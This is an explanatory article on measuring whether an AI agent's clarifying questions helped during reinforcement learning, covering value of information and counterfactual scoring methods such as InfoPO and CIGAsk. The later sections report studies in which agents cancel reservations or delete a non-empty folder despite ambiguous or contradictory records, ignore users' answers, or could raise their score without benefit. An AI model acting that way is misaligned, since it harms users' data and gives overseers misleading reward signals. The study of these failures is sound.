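# Testing whether an AI agent's questions were worth asking during training

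## What makes an agent's question worth asking?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching, filling in forms, running code and talking to the user. Users' requests usually leave something out. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a flight next week without mentioning a departure airport, date or budget. The agent can either guess the missing details or ask for them.

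An agent that guesses what a user wants can buy the wrong ticket. Asking takes up the user's time, and an agent that checks every detail leaves the user with most of the work. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This training can produce an agent that asks too much, too little or about the wrong things, so developers need a way to tell whether a question was worth asking. "Question" here means any request that an agent sends to a user or overseer, either for information ("which airport?") or for permission ("may I delete these files?").

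### How agents practise asking

A training episode starts with a request and a hidden goal $G$ that the request only partly reveals. The agent sees its history $h$, which is everything it has seen and done so far in the episode. At each step it acts or asks a question, and any answer joins the history. When the episode ends, the training environment computes a reward $U$ by comparing the outcome with $G$, sometimes subtracting a penalty for each question. A rollout is one complete attempt, or the rest of an attempt when the agent continues from a given history.

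Training takes far more conversations than people could take part in, so a second language model usually plays the user. This simulated user's instructions include a goal hidden from the agent, and it bases its answers on that goal. In the environments that *EAU* (2026) uses, it reveals the goal only when the agent asks. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the user, gave it the true meaning of each ambiguous query, and let the agent ask up to three questions per rollout. In the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the simulated user also has its own tools, and the agent must guide it through steps that the agent cannot perform itself. *UserRL* (2025) collects eight such training environments and reports that what agents learned in them carried over to other simulated users and, in some evaluations, to real ones.

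Besides being cheap, a simulated user lets the developer replay the same moment without the question. The developer knows the hidden goal and can keep it the same in the replay. They can't do this with a person who has already read and answered the question.

### Why the final reward is not enough

Much of the work on training agents to ask builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in its DeepSeekMath paper and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later applied it at larger scale in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts the same task $n$ times, and each rollout receives an advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

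$$A_i = \frac{U_i - \bar{U}}{s_U + \delta}$$

Here $U_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{U}$ is the group's mean reward, $s_U$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes text from rollouts with positive advantages more likely and text from rollouts with negative advantages less likely. Standard GRPO gives the same advantage to every turn and every token (a word fragment) in a rollout, as *How Much, Then Where* (2026) points out, so a question gets the same credit as everything around it.

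A small case shows the trouble. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, describe an agent that must choose between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times, for a user with an unstated deadline. Suppose the agent attempts this task four times:

- It asks about the deadline, books the right flight and earns 1.
- It asks which airline the user prefers, which cannot separate the two flights, then guesses correctly and earns 1.
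- It asks about the deadline, gets the answer, botches the booking form and earns 0.
- It asks nothing, guesses wrongly and earns 0.

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training on this group reinforces the pointless question about airlines just as much as the successful rollout's question about the deadline. It also discourages the deadline question in the rollout where the form went wrong. Kong and colleagues call such cases "honorable failures" because the agent found out what it needed and then failed at the execution.

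Over many groups, some of this noise averages out. If asking about deadlines raises the success rate, rollouts with that question will tend to beat their group's mean, and the agent will learn to ask it more often. But this learning can be slow, and sometimes it stops. When all four rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal, even if one rollout contained an excellent question. When a group's results are almost uniform, the small standard deviation inflates the advantages, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and so a useless question followed by a lucky guess would get that advantage too.

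The evidence is mixed on whether finer credit improves training. Kong and colleagues report gains of 14% to 16% over GRPO-based methods from rewarding individual turns, while *UserRL* found that scoring whole rollouts worked better than differentiating between turns. The two used different turn-level signals, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a per-question score improves training only if it is a good one. Either way, the final reward can't show a developer whether a particular question helped. To find that out, the developer has to compare the result with what would have happened without the answer.

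### The value of information

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out decision theory's definition of a worthwhile question in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). He objected to the habit of applying Claude Shannon's theory of information outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard argued that a decision maker also has to care about consequences.

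The value of information is the best result a decision maker can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best result they can expect by deciding now. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$ and available actions $a$:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,G)\mid h,q,y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,G)\mid h]$$

The question is worth asking if this exceeds what it costs to ask.

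Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 70% and 30% given the history. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. If the agent acts now, it should choose the likelier reading, which earns 0.7 on average. If it asks first and the user's answer settles the matter, it always acts correctly and earns 1. The question is worth 0.3, so the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is 0.1. If the history instead favours one reading by 95% to 5%, acting at once earns 0.95 on average and the answer adds only 0.05. With the same penalty, the agent should act without asking, even though some doubt remains.

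A question's value depends on the stakes as much as on the agent's doubt. If the right action earns 10 instead of 1, the question at 95% to 5% is worth 0.5, and the agent should ask after all. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent and tests it on guessing games that award 1 for naming the right animal and 10 for the right medical diagnosis. The agent estimates a probability for each candidate goal, simulates the answers a user might give to each candidate question, and revises its probabilities after each simulated answer. It then subtracts a fixed penalty from each question's estimated value. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no net value is positive. Across four kinds of task and various penalties for asking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Those alternatives included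 agents that keep asking until their confidence passes a threshold, regardless of the stakes.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what happens after a mistake. The 70/30 example assumes that a wrong action is final. Suppose instead that the user can correct it, with 0.1 subtracted for the inconvenience. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 on average, while asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so acting is better even though the agent is just as uncertain as before. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that takes corrections into account, and it often concluded that asking first had no advantage over acting and being corrected.

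Information gain, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty, is therefore a poor substitute for value. In the flight example, asking about airlines may teach the agent a good deal about the user, but the question is worth nothing because both flights are on the same airline. Unreliable answers can also make a question worthless. Suppose the user's reply to the 70/30 request is correct only 70% of the time, whichever reading is true. A reply supporting the likelier reading raises its probability to about 84%, while a reply supporting the other reading leaves the two at 50% each. The agent learns something either way, but switching from the reading it initially favored never improves its expected result, so the question has zero value. If replies are correct 80% of the time, the question is worth 0.1, which exactly offsets the penalty for asking.

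In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which may lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid has an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its costs in advance would add 1/96. Knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, twenty-seven times as much, even though the range is only twice as wide, because the company would then know whether it will win and how high it can bid. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the two separate gains combined. Two questions can therefore be worth more together than separately, and a method that scores questions one at a time would miss the extra value.

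Howard described this perfect knowledge as the services of a clairvoyant, and used its value as an upper limit on what any real investigation could be worth. The same limit applies to an agent's questions, so in the 70/30 case, no answer about which reading is correct can be worth more than 0.3.

### Before the answer and after it

All of these figures are expected values, which the agent could in principle calculate before it asks. The realised gain in a single episode can be different. In the 70/30 example with a reliable user, 70% of the answers confirm the reading the agent would have acted on anyway, so the gain is 0. The other 30% turn a failure into a success, a gain of 1. Averaged over many episodes, the gain is 0.3, which matches the expected value.

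The realised value of a question can be negative when the user is unreliable. If replies are correct 80% of the time, the reply prevents a mistake in 24% of episodes, leads the agent to abandon the right action in 14%, and makes no difference in 62%. Asking was still reasonable in all of these episodes. A test that scores one answer in one episode measures the realised value, so it can easily mark a good question as useless when the answer changes nothing. Scores need to be averaged over many episodes before they show much about whether the agent asks well.

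### The ideal decision maker and the agent in training

Howard's definition also assumes that whoever receives the answer makes the best possible use of it. The two "max" signs in the formula express that assumption. Information therefore never has negative value before subtracting its cost, because an ideal decision maker can ignore it.

A model halfway through training is not an ideal decision maker. Suppose two agents receive the same 70/30 request, ask the same question and get the same reliable answer. One acts on the answer, and its success rate rises from 0.7 to 1. The other follows the likelier reading whatever the user says, and stays at 0.7. In Howard's sense the question was worth 0.3 in both cases, but the second agent gained nothing from it. A third agent might get confused by the longer conversation and succeed only 60% of the time, in which case asking lowered its success rate.

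The gain from an answer for the agent as it now is can be called its policy-relative value ("policy" being the usual term for the behaviour a model has learned). Huang and colleagues define it as

$$g_\pi(h,q) = Q^{\pi}(h,q) - V^{\pi}(h)$$

where $Q^{\pi}(h,q)$ is the expected result if the agent asks $q$ at history $h$ and then continues in its usual way, and $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the expected result if it simply continues. They estimate the difference by running the agent both ways from the same history and hidden goal. "Simply continues" leaves the agent free to ask questions of its own later on, so $g_\pi$ measures what this question adds to what the agent would have found out anyway.

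The value of an answer changes during training, even when the question and the preceding history stay the same. Suppose an early version of the agent succeeds 50% of the time without the answer and 60% with it, so the answer is worth 0.1. Once the agent has learned to use answers, it might succeed 70% of the time without the answer and 100% with it, which raises the value to 0.3. If it later learns to infer the user's wishes from earlier bookings, it might succeed 95% of the time without the answer and still 100% with it. The value would then be 0.05, and a label given to the question early in training would be wrong.

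Policy-relative value and ideal value are both needed to judge a question. If an agent asks the right question but then always fills in the booking form incorrectly, the question's policy-relative value is zero. That is accurate as a measure of what the question achieved, but misleading as a judgement of the decision to ask. The question's ideal value is positive because it was the right one to ask, but that value doesn't reflect the fact that nobody benefited.

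### How asking goes wrong, and the tests for it

Some questions aren't worth asking because the agent doesn't need the answer. Li and colleagues measured the effect of asking needlessly on a set of questions about financial tables, where 16% of the questions were ambiguous. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.312 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer when it answered everything directly, and 0.177 when a prompt made it ask a question before every answer.

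A question can also be uninformative because it is too vague to draw out the missing fact, or because it is about something that doesn't affect the choice, like the airline in the flight example. Or the agent may ask a good question and then ignore the user's answer.

An agent can also fail to ask a question it needed to ask. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on example conversations that included clarifying questions, and afterwards it asked about none of the ambiguous queries. More reasoning may not help either, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. This fault is easy to miss because a method that scores questions has nothing to score when the agent asks none.

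An agent can ask unnecessary questions and also fail to ask necessary ones. When Li and colleagues let the untrained model choose between asking and answering, it asked a question for about 41% of the clear queries and 33% of the ambiguous ones, so its overall rate of asking would have looked moderate.

Two of the tests for these faults rely on teacher forcing, which means scoring a fixed text with a model in one pass, without generating anything new. The model takes in a context followed by a text $y_1, \ldots, y_L$ that already exists, and computes how probable each token was given what came before it. The sum of the logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole text:

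$$\log P(y \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_k \mid \text{context}, y_{<k})$$

A developer can score the same text with and without the user's answer in context, and attribute the difference in scores to the answer. Because the text is fixed, the randomness of generating a new reply doesn't affect the comparison. Scoring is also fast, because the model processes all the tokens in parallel instead of generating them one at a time.

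The masked-answer test measures how much the probability of the agent's actual next action changes when the user's answer is replaced with a placeholder. If the agent ignored the answer, the probability should change little or not at all. The answer-likelihood test compares the probability that a model assigns to the known correct result with and without the user's answer. A question that drew out nothing relevant should get a low score.

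The other tests measure results or habits of asking. In a paired-rollout test, the agent continues from the same history and hidden goal with and without the question, and the developer compares the rewards. In a no-question run, the agent attempts the whole task without being able to ask questions. If it regularly succeeds, the task did not require a question. The asking-rate test checks, over many cases, whether the agent asks more often when its measured uncertainty is higher.

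## Did the answer change what the agent did next?

An agent may ask which airport the user wants to leave from, hear "Oslo", and then run the same search it would have run anyway. The masked-answer test can detect this. Kong and colleagues use it in their training method, InfoPO, to score each turn of a conversation. The score depends only on the agent's own probabilities, so the developer doesn't need to know the user's hidden goal or decide in advance which questions are sensible.

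### Scoring the same action twice

Suppose the agent has history $h$, asks a question and gets the answer $o$. Its next action, which may be a tool call or another message, is a sequence of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_L$. InfoPO keeps these tokens and scores them twice by teacher forcing, once with the real answer in the history and once with the sentence "No information found." in its place. The score is the average difference in log-probability:

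$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\log \pi(y_k\mid h,o,y_{<k})-\log \pi(y_k\mid h,\varnothing,y_{<k})\Big)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the placeholder sentence. The score goes to the turn in which the agent asked the question, not to the action that followed, because the aim is to credit the agent for getting the answer. InfoPO treats the result of a tool call like a user's reply.

Suppose an action is a single token, the name of an airport. If the agent gives that token a probability of 0.9 with the answer and 0.3 without it, the score is ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the score is zero. The score can also be negative, because an agent that samples its tokens will sometimes take an action that the answer made less likely. If the probabilities were 0.3 with the answer and 0.9 without it, the score would be about −1.1.

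Teacher forcing keeps the randomness of generation out of this comparison and requires no new replies from the simulated user. The extra scoring passes still made training take about 1.6 times as long in Kong and colleagues' runs.

Dividing by $L$ stops long actions from scoring highly just because they are long, but it also dilutes the effect of short, important details. A booking call might have 20 tokens, only one of which, the airport, depends on the answer. If that token's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the score is 1.1/20, or about 0.055. A reply that repeats the user's answer may contain more tokens that depend on it, so it could give the question a higher score than the booking call would.

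### What the score means on average

Kong and colleagues prove two theorems about the score. Both concern a version without the division by $L$, and with a different baseline. Instead of a placeholder, the proofs use the agent's average behaviour over all the answers that the user might have given:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\pi(a\mid h,o)\big]$$

With this baseline, the expected score equals the mutual information between the answer $O$ and the next action $A$, given the history:

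$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(A\mid h,O)}{\bar\pi(A\mid h)}\right] = I(O;A\mid h)$$

Mutual information measures how much an observer would learn about the action from the answer. It is zero if the agent acts the same way whatever the user says. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by the probability of the answer gives the joint probability of answer and action, divided by the product of their separate probabilities. The expected logarithm of that ratio is, by definition, mutual information.

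In the 70/30 example from the previous section, suppose the user is reliable and the agent always does what the user says. Averaged over the possible answers, the agent takes the likelier action 70% of the time. An answer that supports the likelier reading scores ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, and an answer that supports the other reading scores ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. The average is 0.61 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Answers that confirm the agent's guess score lower, which is a problem when the question was useful.

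The other theorem says that an agent can't succeed reliably without a minimum total score. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely goals and the agent must identify the right one with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Then, according to the theorem, the scores over the whole episode must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \ge \log M - H_b(\delta) - \delta\log(M-1)$$

where $H_b(\delta) = -\delta\log\delta-(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$. With eight goals, certain success requires a total of ln 8, about 2.08 nats, and a 90% success rate requires about 1.56. The idea is that an agent whose actions don't depend on the answers can only guess, and will be right one time in eight.

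As stated, though, the theorem is wrong for an agent that uses an answer late. Suppose the agent asks which of eight flights to book and gets a clear answer. It then logs in to the booking site, as it would have done whatever the user said, and books the right flight. The answer had no effect on the next action, the login, and the login confirmation had no effect on the booking because it was the same for every answer. The total score is therefore zero, even though the agent always succeeds.

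In their proof, Kong and colleagues split the influence on each action into the effect of the newest answer and the lingering effect of earlier ones. The error comes when they drop the lingering effect on the grounds that earlier answers are already part of the history. The minimum holds for a total that includes both effects, but InfoPO's score measures only the effect of the newest answer. The theorem is safe to use only for agents that act on each answer immediately.

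### The placeholder is also a message

InfoPO's code doesn't average over possible answers, which would require knowing what they are and how likely each one is. Using a fixed placeholder changes what the score measures. Leaving aside the division by $L$, the expected score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(A\mid h,O)}{\pi(A\mid h,\varnothing)}\right] = I(O;A\mid h) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h,\varnothing)\big)$$

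The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's average behaviour after real answers and its behaviour after the placeholder. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative, so on average the placeholder can only inflate the score.

The inflation can be large. Suppose Oslo and Bergen are equally likely, and the agent books from Oslo with probability 0.9 if the user says Oslo and 0.1 if the user says Bergen. Its average probability of booking from Oslo is 0.5, so when the user says Oslo and the agent books from there, the score in the proof is ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59. An agent that reads "No information found." will probably ask again instead of booking. If that lowers its probability of booking from Oslo to 0.05, the score in the code is ln(0.9/0.05), about 2.9. Most of that score comes from the agent's reaction to the placeholder.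 An agent could even ignore what users say and go ahead whenever it gets some reply, and its questions would still get positive scores although the mutual information is zero.

Kong and colleagues checked whether the choice of placeholder matters by comparing four during training:

| Placeholder | Mean divergence from behaviour with the real answer |
|---|---|
| "No information found." | 0.207 |
| "Empty observation." | 0.193 |
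| Random tokens | 0.220 |
| A repeated padding or unknown-word token | 0.205 |

None of the alternatives differed significantly from the default, which is decent evidence that the average doesn't depend on the placeholder's exact wording. But training uses the scores of individual questions, and two placeholders with the same average can still rank those questions differently. The check also can't show that any of the four placeholders comes close to the baseline in the proof, because none of them averages over answers that a user might plausibly give.

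Other experiments suggest that bland placeholders affect agents in similar ways, but that agents react strongly to some messages about missing information. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes agents whose search tool refused to answer when it had nothing relevant. Two agents that tended to respect these refusals declined to answer in 79.5% of cases after a bare refusal, 79.4% after an empty list, and 92.5% after a direct instruction.

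Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, replaced an order record with an error message in 53 retail tasks from τ²-bench and measured the probability Qwen3-8B gave to each of 17 possible next actions. The error message raised the probability of looking up the order again in 34 tasks and lowered it in only two. In many of the other tasks, the model was already almost certain to look something up. Replacing an answer with text that reads like an error can therefore itself prompt an action, which makes the agent's usual next step look more dependent on the answer than it was.

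Studies of communication between simpler agents used a baseline closer to the one in the proof. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication. The experimenter replaces the message one agent receives from another with each possible message in turn, then computes the mutual information between message and action. This was practical because the agents had a small, fixed set of messages. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead trained a separate model to predict what the listening agent would do without seeing the message, so it needed no placeholder.

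A developer with a simulated user could do something similar by having it answer the same question several times, each time with a different hidden goal that fits the history. The agent would compute the probability of its actual next action after each answer, and the average of these probabilities approximates $\bar\pi$. This requires generating the alternative answers and running an extra scoring pass for each one, and it works only if the alternative goals are realistic.

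### Does the score pick out good actions?

A score that measures change might reward any change, including one caused by the agent getting confused. To check, Kong and colleagues labelled actions from τ²-bench after the fact, without using the labels in training. They counted an action as good if it was a working tool call, neither misused nor repeated, or a message that was neither empty nor repeated. Meaningless actions included invalid or repeated tool calls, repeated clarifications, empty messages and ending the conversation too early. Sensible lookups that failed, such as a search for an order missing from the database, went into a separate category because the agent can still learn from them.

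The average score was 0.380 for good actions and 0.017 for meaningless ones, with medians of 0.247 and 0.012. Kong and colleagues also grouped the scores by the quality of the next action, whose tokens the test compares. Good next actions depended more on the preceding answer than meaningless ones did (0.275 versus 0.098). The gap was wider for tool calls alone (0.553 versus 0.110).

The score separates working actions from broken ones very well on this benchmark. That is useful early in training, when agents produce many broken actions, but the test is fairly easy. If the agent repeats a lookup, the result is already in the history, so hiding the second copy should change very little. The labels also don't measure whether a question was relevant. A new, well-formed question about the user's favourite airline would count as good even when both flights are on the same airline. Showing that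 the score favours relevant questions would require labels that depend on what the task requires.

### Letting the agent act again

A simpler variant removes the answer, lets the agent generate a new action, and compares it with the original action. The developer can then see what the agent would have done instead, while the masked-answer score shows only whether the original action became more or less likely.

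Two freshly generated actions can differ even when the history is identical, so one new action isn't enough. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) deals with this by generating 16 continuations with a piece of the history and 16 without it. It compares them by tool name and arguments, or by the visible reply if the agent calls no tool, using the Jaccard distance between two sets of tokens $A$ and $B$:

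$$d(A,B) = 1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For example, a call with the tokens "book", "Oslo" and "Monday" and a call with "book", "Bergen" and "Monday" share two of four distinct tokens, so the distance between them is 0.5. A significance test then checks whether the two groups of actions differ by more than chance would explain.

The experiment removed parts of the agent's earlier reasoning, but the procedure would be the same for a user's answers. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, removing reasoning that a language model had marked as wasteful changed the next action significantly in 3.0% of turns, while removing all earlier reasoning did so in 25.0%. On MCP-Atlas, the figures were 10.5% and 37.9%. With 16 samples on each side, the method will miss small shifts, so the removed text may have had an effect even where no change was detected.

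A developer could save money by turning off the randomness and generating a single action each way. That would show whether the agent's most likely action changed, but it would miss an answer that raised that action's probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Comparing only tool names would be worse, because users often supply a date, an address or an airport, which changes a tool call's arguments but not the tool. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, which scored only tool names, replacing the customer's payment method with somebody else's never changed the model's most likely tool, but the model might still have charged the wrong card.

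### Giving the agent a different answer

Agents often fill in missing information with a default assumption. If the user's answer matches that default, removing it can leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, even if a different answer would have changed it. Replacing the answer with its opposite avoids this problem. If the user said "refund it" and the agent would also have issued the refund after "don't refund it", the answer didn't affect the agent's decision.

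Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested both kinds of change on three agents in tasks such as issuing refunds. In 43 tasks where one record was decisive, they made that record unavailable. The agents became 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but still acted in about half of the tasks. In 22 of the tasks, Lin and colleagues also altered the record so that it ruled the action out, which made the agents 55 to 70 points less likely to act. The numbers aren't strictly comparable because the second change covered only some of the tasks, but the agents responded more to evidence against acting than to missing evidence.

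With the record still missing, they also tried a message in which the requester claimed to have checked it and found it satisfactory. This made the agents more cautious, presumably the opposite of what the requester wanted. One agent went from acting in 23 of 43 tasks to 6, another from 20 to 10, and the third from 23 to 6.

Swapping answers can be combined with teacher forcing, so that the agent doesn't have to generate anything. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the probability of the same failed tool call under several versions of the history. In one version, the agent had not yet made the call. In the others, it had, and the reply reported failure, reported success, or only acknowledged the call. The six models had only 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Including the failed call and its error message in the history made the models more likely to repeat the call,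 by about 1.03 nats per token.

Most of that effect was copying. Keeping the failed call in the history, followed by a neutral acknowledgement, produced 83% of it. The message's content about success or failure mattered much less. The masked-answer test may have the same problem, because a placeholder removes the answer's words along with its meaning. If a user mentions a flight number and the agent repeats it in its next message, some of the score may come from copying.

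A well-designed swap can keep the words almost constant. A developer could compare "the morning flight, not the evening one" with "the evening flight, not the morning one", so that the agent could copy either option from either answer. Gumaan found that larger models within the same family copied less, so the 83% may not apply to a frontier model. But the control takes little enough effort to be worth adding whenever a question offers a choice between named options.

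### Late effects and harmful changes

All of these variants look at the next action, but some answers matter only later. An agent might learn a user's budget at the start of a conversation and not need it until it has found several hotels. Xu and colleagues saw a similar delay when they changed the status in an order record to a false but valid one. Immediately afterwards, the model's preferred action moved away from the benchmark's reference solution in no more tasks than it moved towards it. Two steps later, it had moved away in ten of the 39 tasks and towards it in one.

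The test can also score later actions. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* measures how all of a speaker's previous messages influence each action, not just the latest message. With a language-model agent, though, removing the user's answer may not remove the information in it. If the user answers "Oslo", the agent may write "Searching for flights from Oslo", which keeps the answer in the history. Masking every trace of it would be difficult. The agent could instead redo the rest of the task without the answer, but the test would then compare whole rollouts.

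A low score may also mean either that the question was pointless or that the agent ignored a good answer. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things like cancel a customer's reservation when two reservations matched the name. If the search results listed both, the agents that could reliably handle a single match went ahead in 24% of attempts. If the results listed only one but gave the total as two, they went ahead in 65%. Both versions showed that the request was ambiguous, and most of the agents could state the total correctly when asked, so they had the information but often didn't act on it. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study always looked up the second reservation and then never cancelled either one.

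A high score doesn't mean the agent did better. An agent could book from Bergen whenever the user says Oslo, and from Oslo whenever the user says Bergen. The mutual information between the user's answers and the agent's actions would be as high as for an agent that always obeys, but every booking would be wrong. Kong and colleagues add the score to the final reward instead of training on it alone, partly to stop the agent from seeking answers that change its behaviour without any benefit.

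In a less contrived case from Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a user asked an agent to delete a folder that the record showed had one item in it. Agents went ahead in 67% of attempts. When the user also falsely claimed that the folder was empty, this fell to 28%, because more agents checked and noticed the contradiction. In the reservation tasks, falsely claiming that there was only one reservation had the opposite effect, and agents cancelled the one they could see in 78% of attempts, up from 65%. The user's words changed the agents' behaviour in both experiments, but reduced mistakes only in the first.

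## Did the answer make the correct result more likely?

The answer-likelihood test gives a question credit only when the user's answer makes a known correct result more likely, whereas the masked-answer test gives credit for any change in the agent's behaviour, even a harmful one.

Li and colleagues use this test in a training method called CIGAsk. Their score, Counterfactual Information Gain, is

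$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*\mid h,q,o) - \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*\mid h,q,\varnothing)$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct result, $h$ is the history, $q$ is the agent's question, $o$ is the user's answer, and $\varnothing$ shows that the answer has been removed. $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, whose weights stay fixed so that the score doesn't drift as the agent learns. Both terms are computed with teacher forcing.

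### The missing year

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a financial table lists a company's deferred tax assets for 2018 and 2019. The user asks for the operating loss carryforward, meaning the 2019 figure, 73,260. A model not trained to ask questions responds, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats that the query is about the operating loss carryforward, and the model answers 131,028, wrongly combining the two years. The trained agent asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and answers correctly.

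Suppose the reference model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.45 before the user replies. A reply that only repeats the query doesn't change this, so the vague question scores zero. If a reply that names the year raises the probability to 0.9, the question about the period scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The test works only if the simulated user doesn't reveal the result. If the user replied "73,260", the probability of the correct result would jump even if the question was bad. Li and colleagues therefore told the simulated user never to mention numbers from the table, to supply only the detail the agent asked for, and to push back on vague questions.

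A simulated user that misreports its goal causes the opposite problem, because a good question gets a low score. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose replies were consistent with its goal in only one of eight ambiguous cases they checked by hand. In one case, the agent asked which expense the user meant, and the simulated user named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. The agent trained with this user reached an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, of 0.677, compared with 0.795 for the agent trained with GPT-4o. A 7-billion-parameter user got all eight cases right, and the agent trained with it reached 0.783.

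The reference model does the scoring, so the score doesn't depend on whether the agent uses the answer. In the 70/30 example with a reliable user, an agent that ignores the user gets zero on the masked-answer test. Its question still averages 0.61 nats on the answer-likelihood test if the reference model starts with the right probabilities and treats the user's answer as certain. The answer-likelihood test is therefore better for judging the question than for judging what the agent did with the answer.

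### Does the score improve training?

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the information score on PACIFIC, the set of financial questions described earlier. Both versions received a bonus for asking about ambiguous queries. Removing the score lowered F1 from 0.795 to 0.744 overall, and from 0.768 to 0.700 in the cases where the agent asked a question.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so we can't directly tell how much the results would vary between runs. The comparison without the bonus provides a little more evidence, because removing the score lowered F1 by a similar amount there, from 0.736 to 0.683 overall and from 0.733 to 0.657 where the agent asked a question.

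The figures for cases where the agent asked are harder to interpret, because each agent chose when to ask. The agent that had both the score and the bonus asked a question on about 26% of the clear queries, compared with 17% for the agent that had only the bonus. Clear queries made up about 61% of the cases where the first agent asked, compared with 53% for the second. If clear queries are easier, some of the difference between 0.768 and 0.700 comes from this mix. The overall F1 score doesn't have this problem, since both agents were given the same 1,952 queries.

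The effect was larger in a 3-billion-parameter model. Without the score, the model learned to ask questions about as often as with it, but its F1 after asking fell to nearly zero. In that run, at least, the agent learned from the final reward and the bonus to ask questions, but not which questions to ask.

### Scoring searches and reading

Other researchers have used the same idea to score steps that don't involve a user. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, apply it to web searches in a method called IGPO. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, applies it to an agent that chooses which documents to read. *TIPS* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to each stretch of reasoning and the tool call that follows. The methods also differ in which model does the scoring:

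| Method | Step that gets the credit | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk, Li and colleagues | A question to the user | Fixed reference model |
| IGPO, Wang and colleagues | A search | The agent in training |
| CIGPO, Dou | Reading a document | Fixed reference model |
| *TIPS* | Reasoning and a tool call | Teacher model |

IGPO subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A2TGPO*, write its score for turn $t$ as

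$$\mathrm{ig}_t = p(y^*\mid h_t)-p(y^*\mid h_{t-1})$$

where $h_t$ is the history after turn $t$ and $p$ is the average probability per token (the geometric mean), which keeps long answers from scoring low just for being long. The baseline is the history before the whole turn. CIGAsk's baseline instead keeps the agent's question and removes only the reply, which matters when the question contains a guess. If an agent asks "Do you mean 2019?", those words alone may make the 2019 figure more likely. A score in the style of IGPO would include that increase, while CIGAsk's score would include only what the user's "yes" added.

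The evidence that these scores improve search agents is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that IGPO consistently outperformed strong baselines, and Xie and colleagues report that TIPS raised exact-match accuracy by 11.8% relative to PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. But Chen and colleagues compared IGPO with ordinary GRPO on three models and two groups of question-answering benchmarks, and IGPO's average score was 0.15 to 0.31 points higher in five of the six comparisons and 1.1 points lower in the other.

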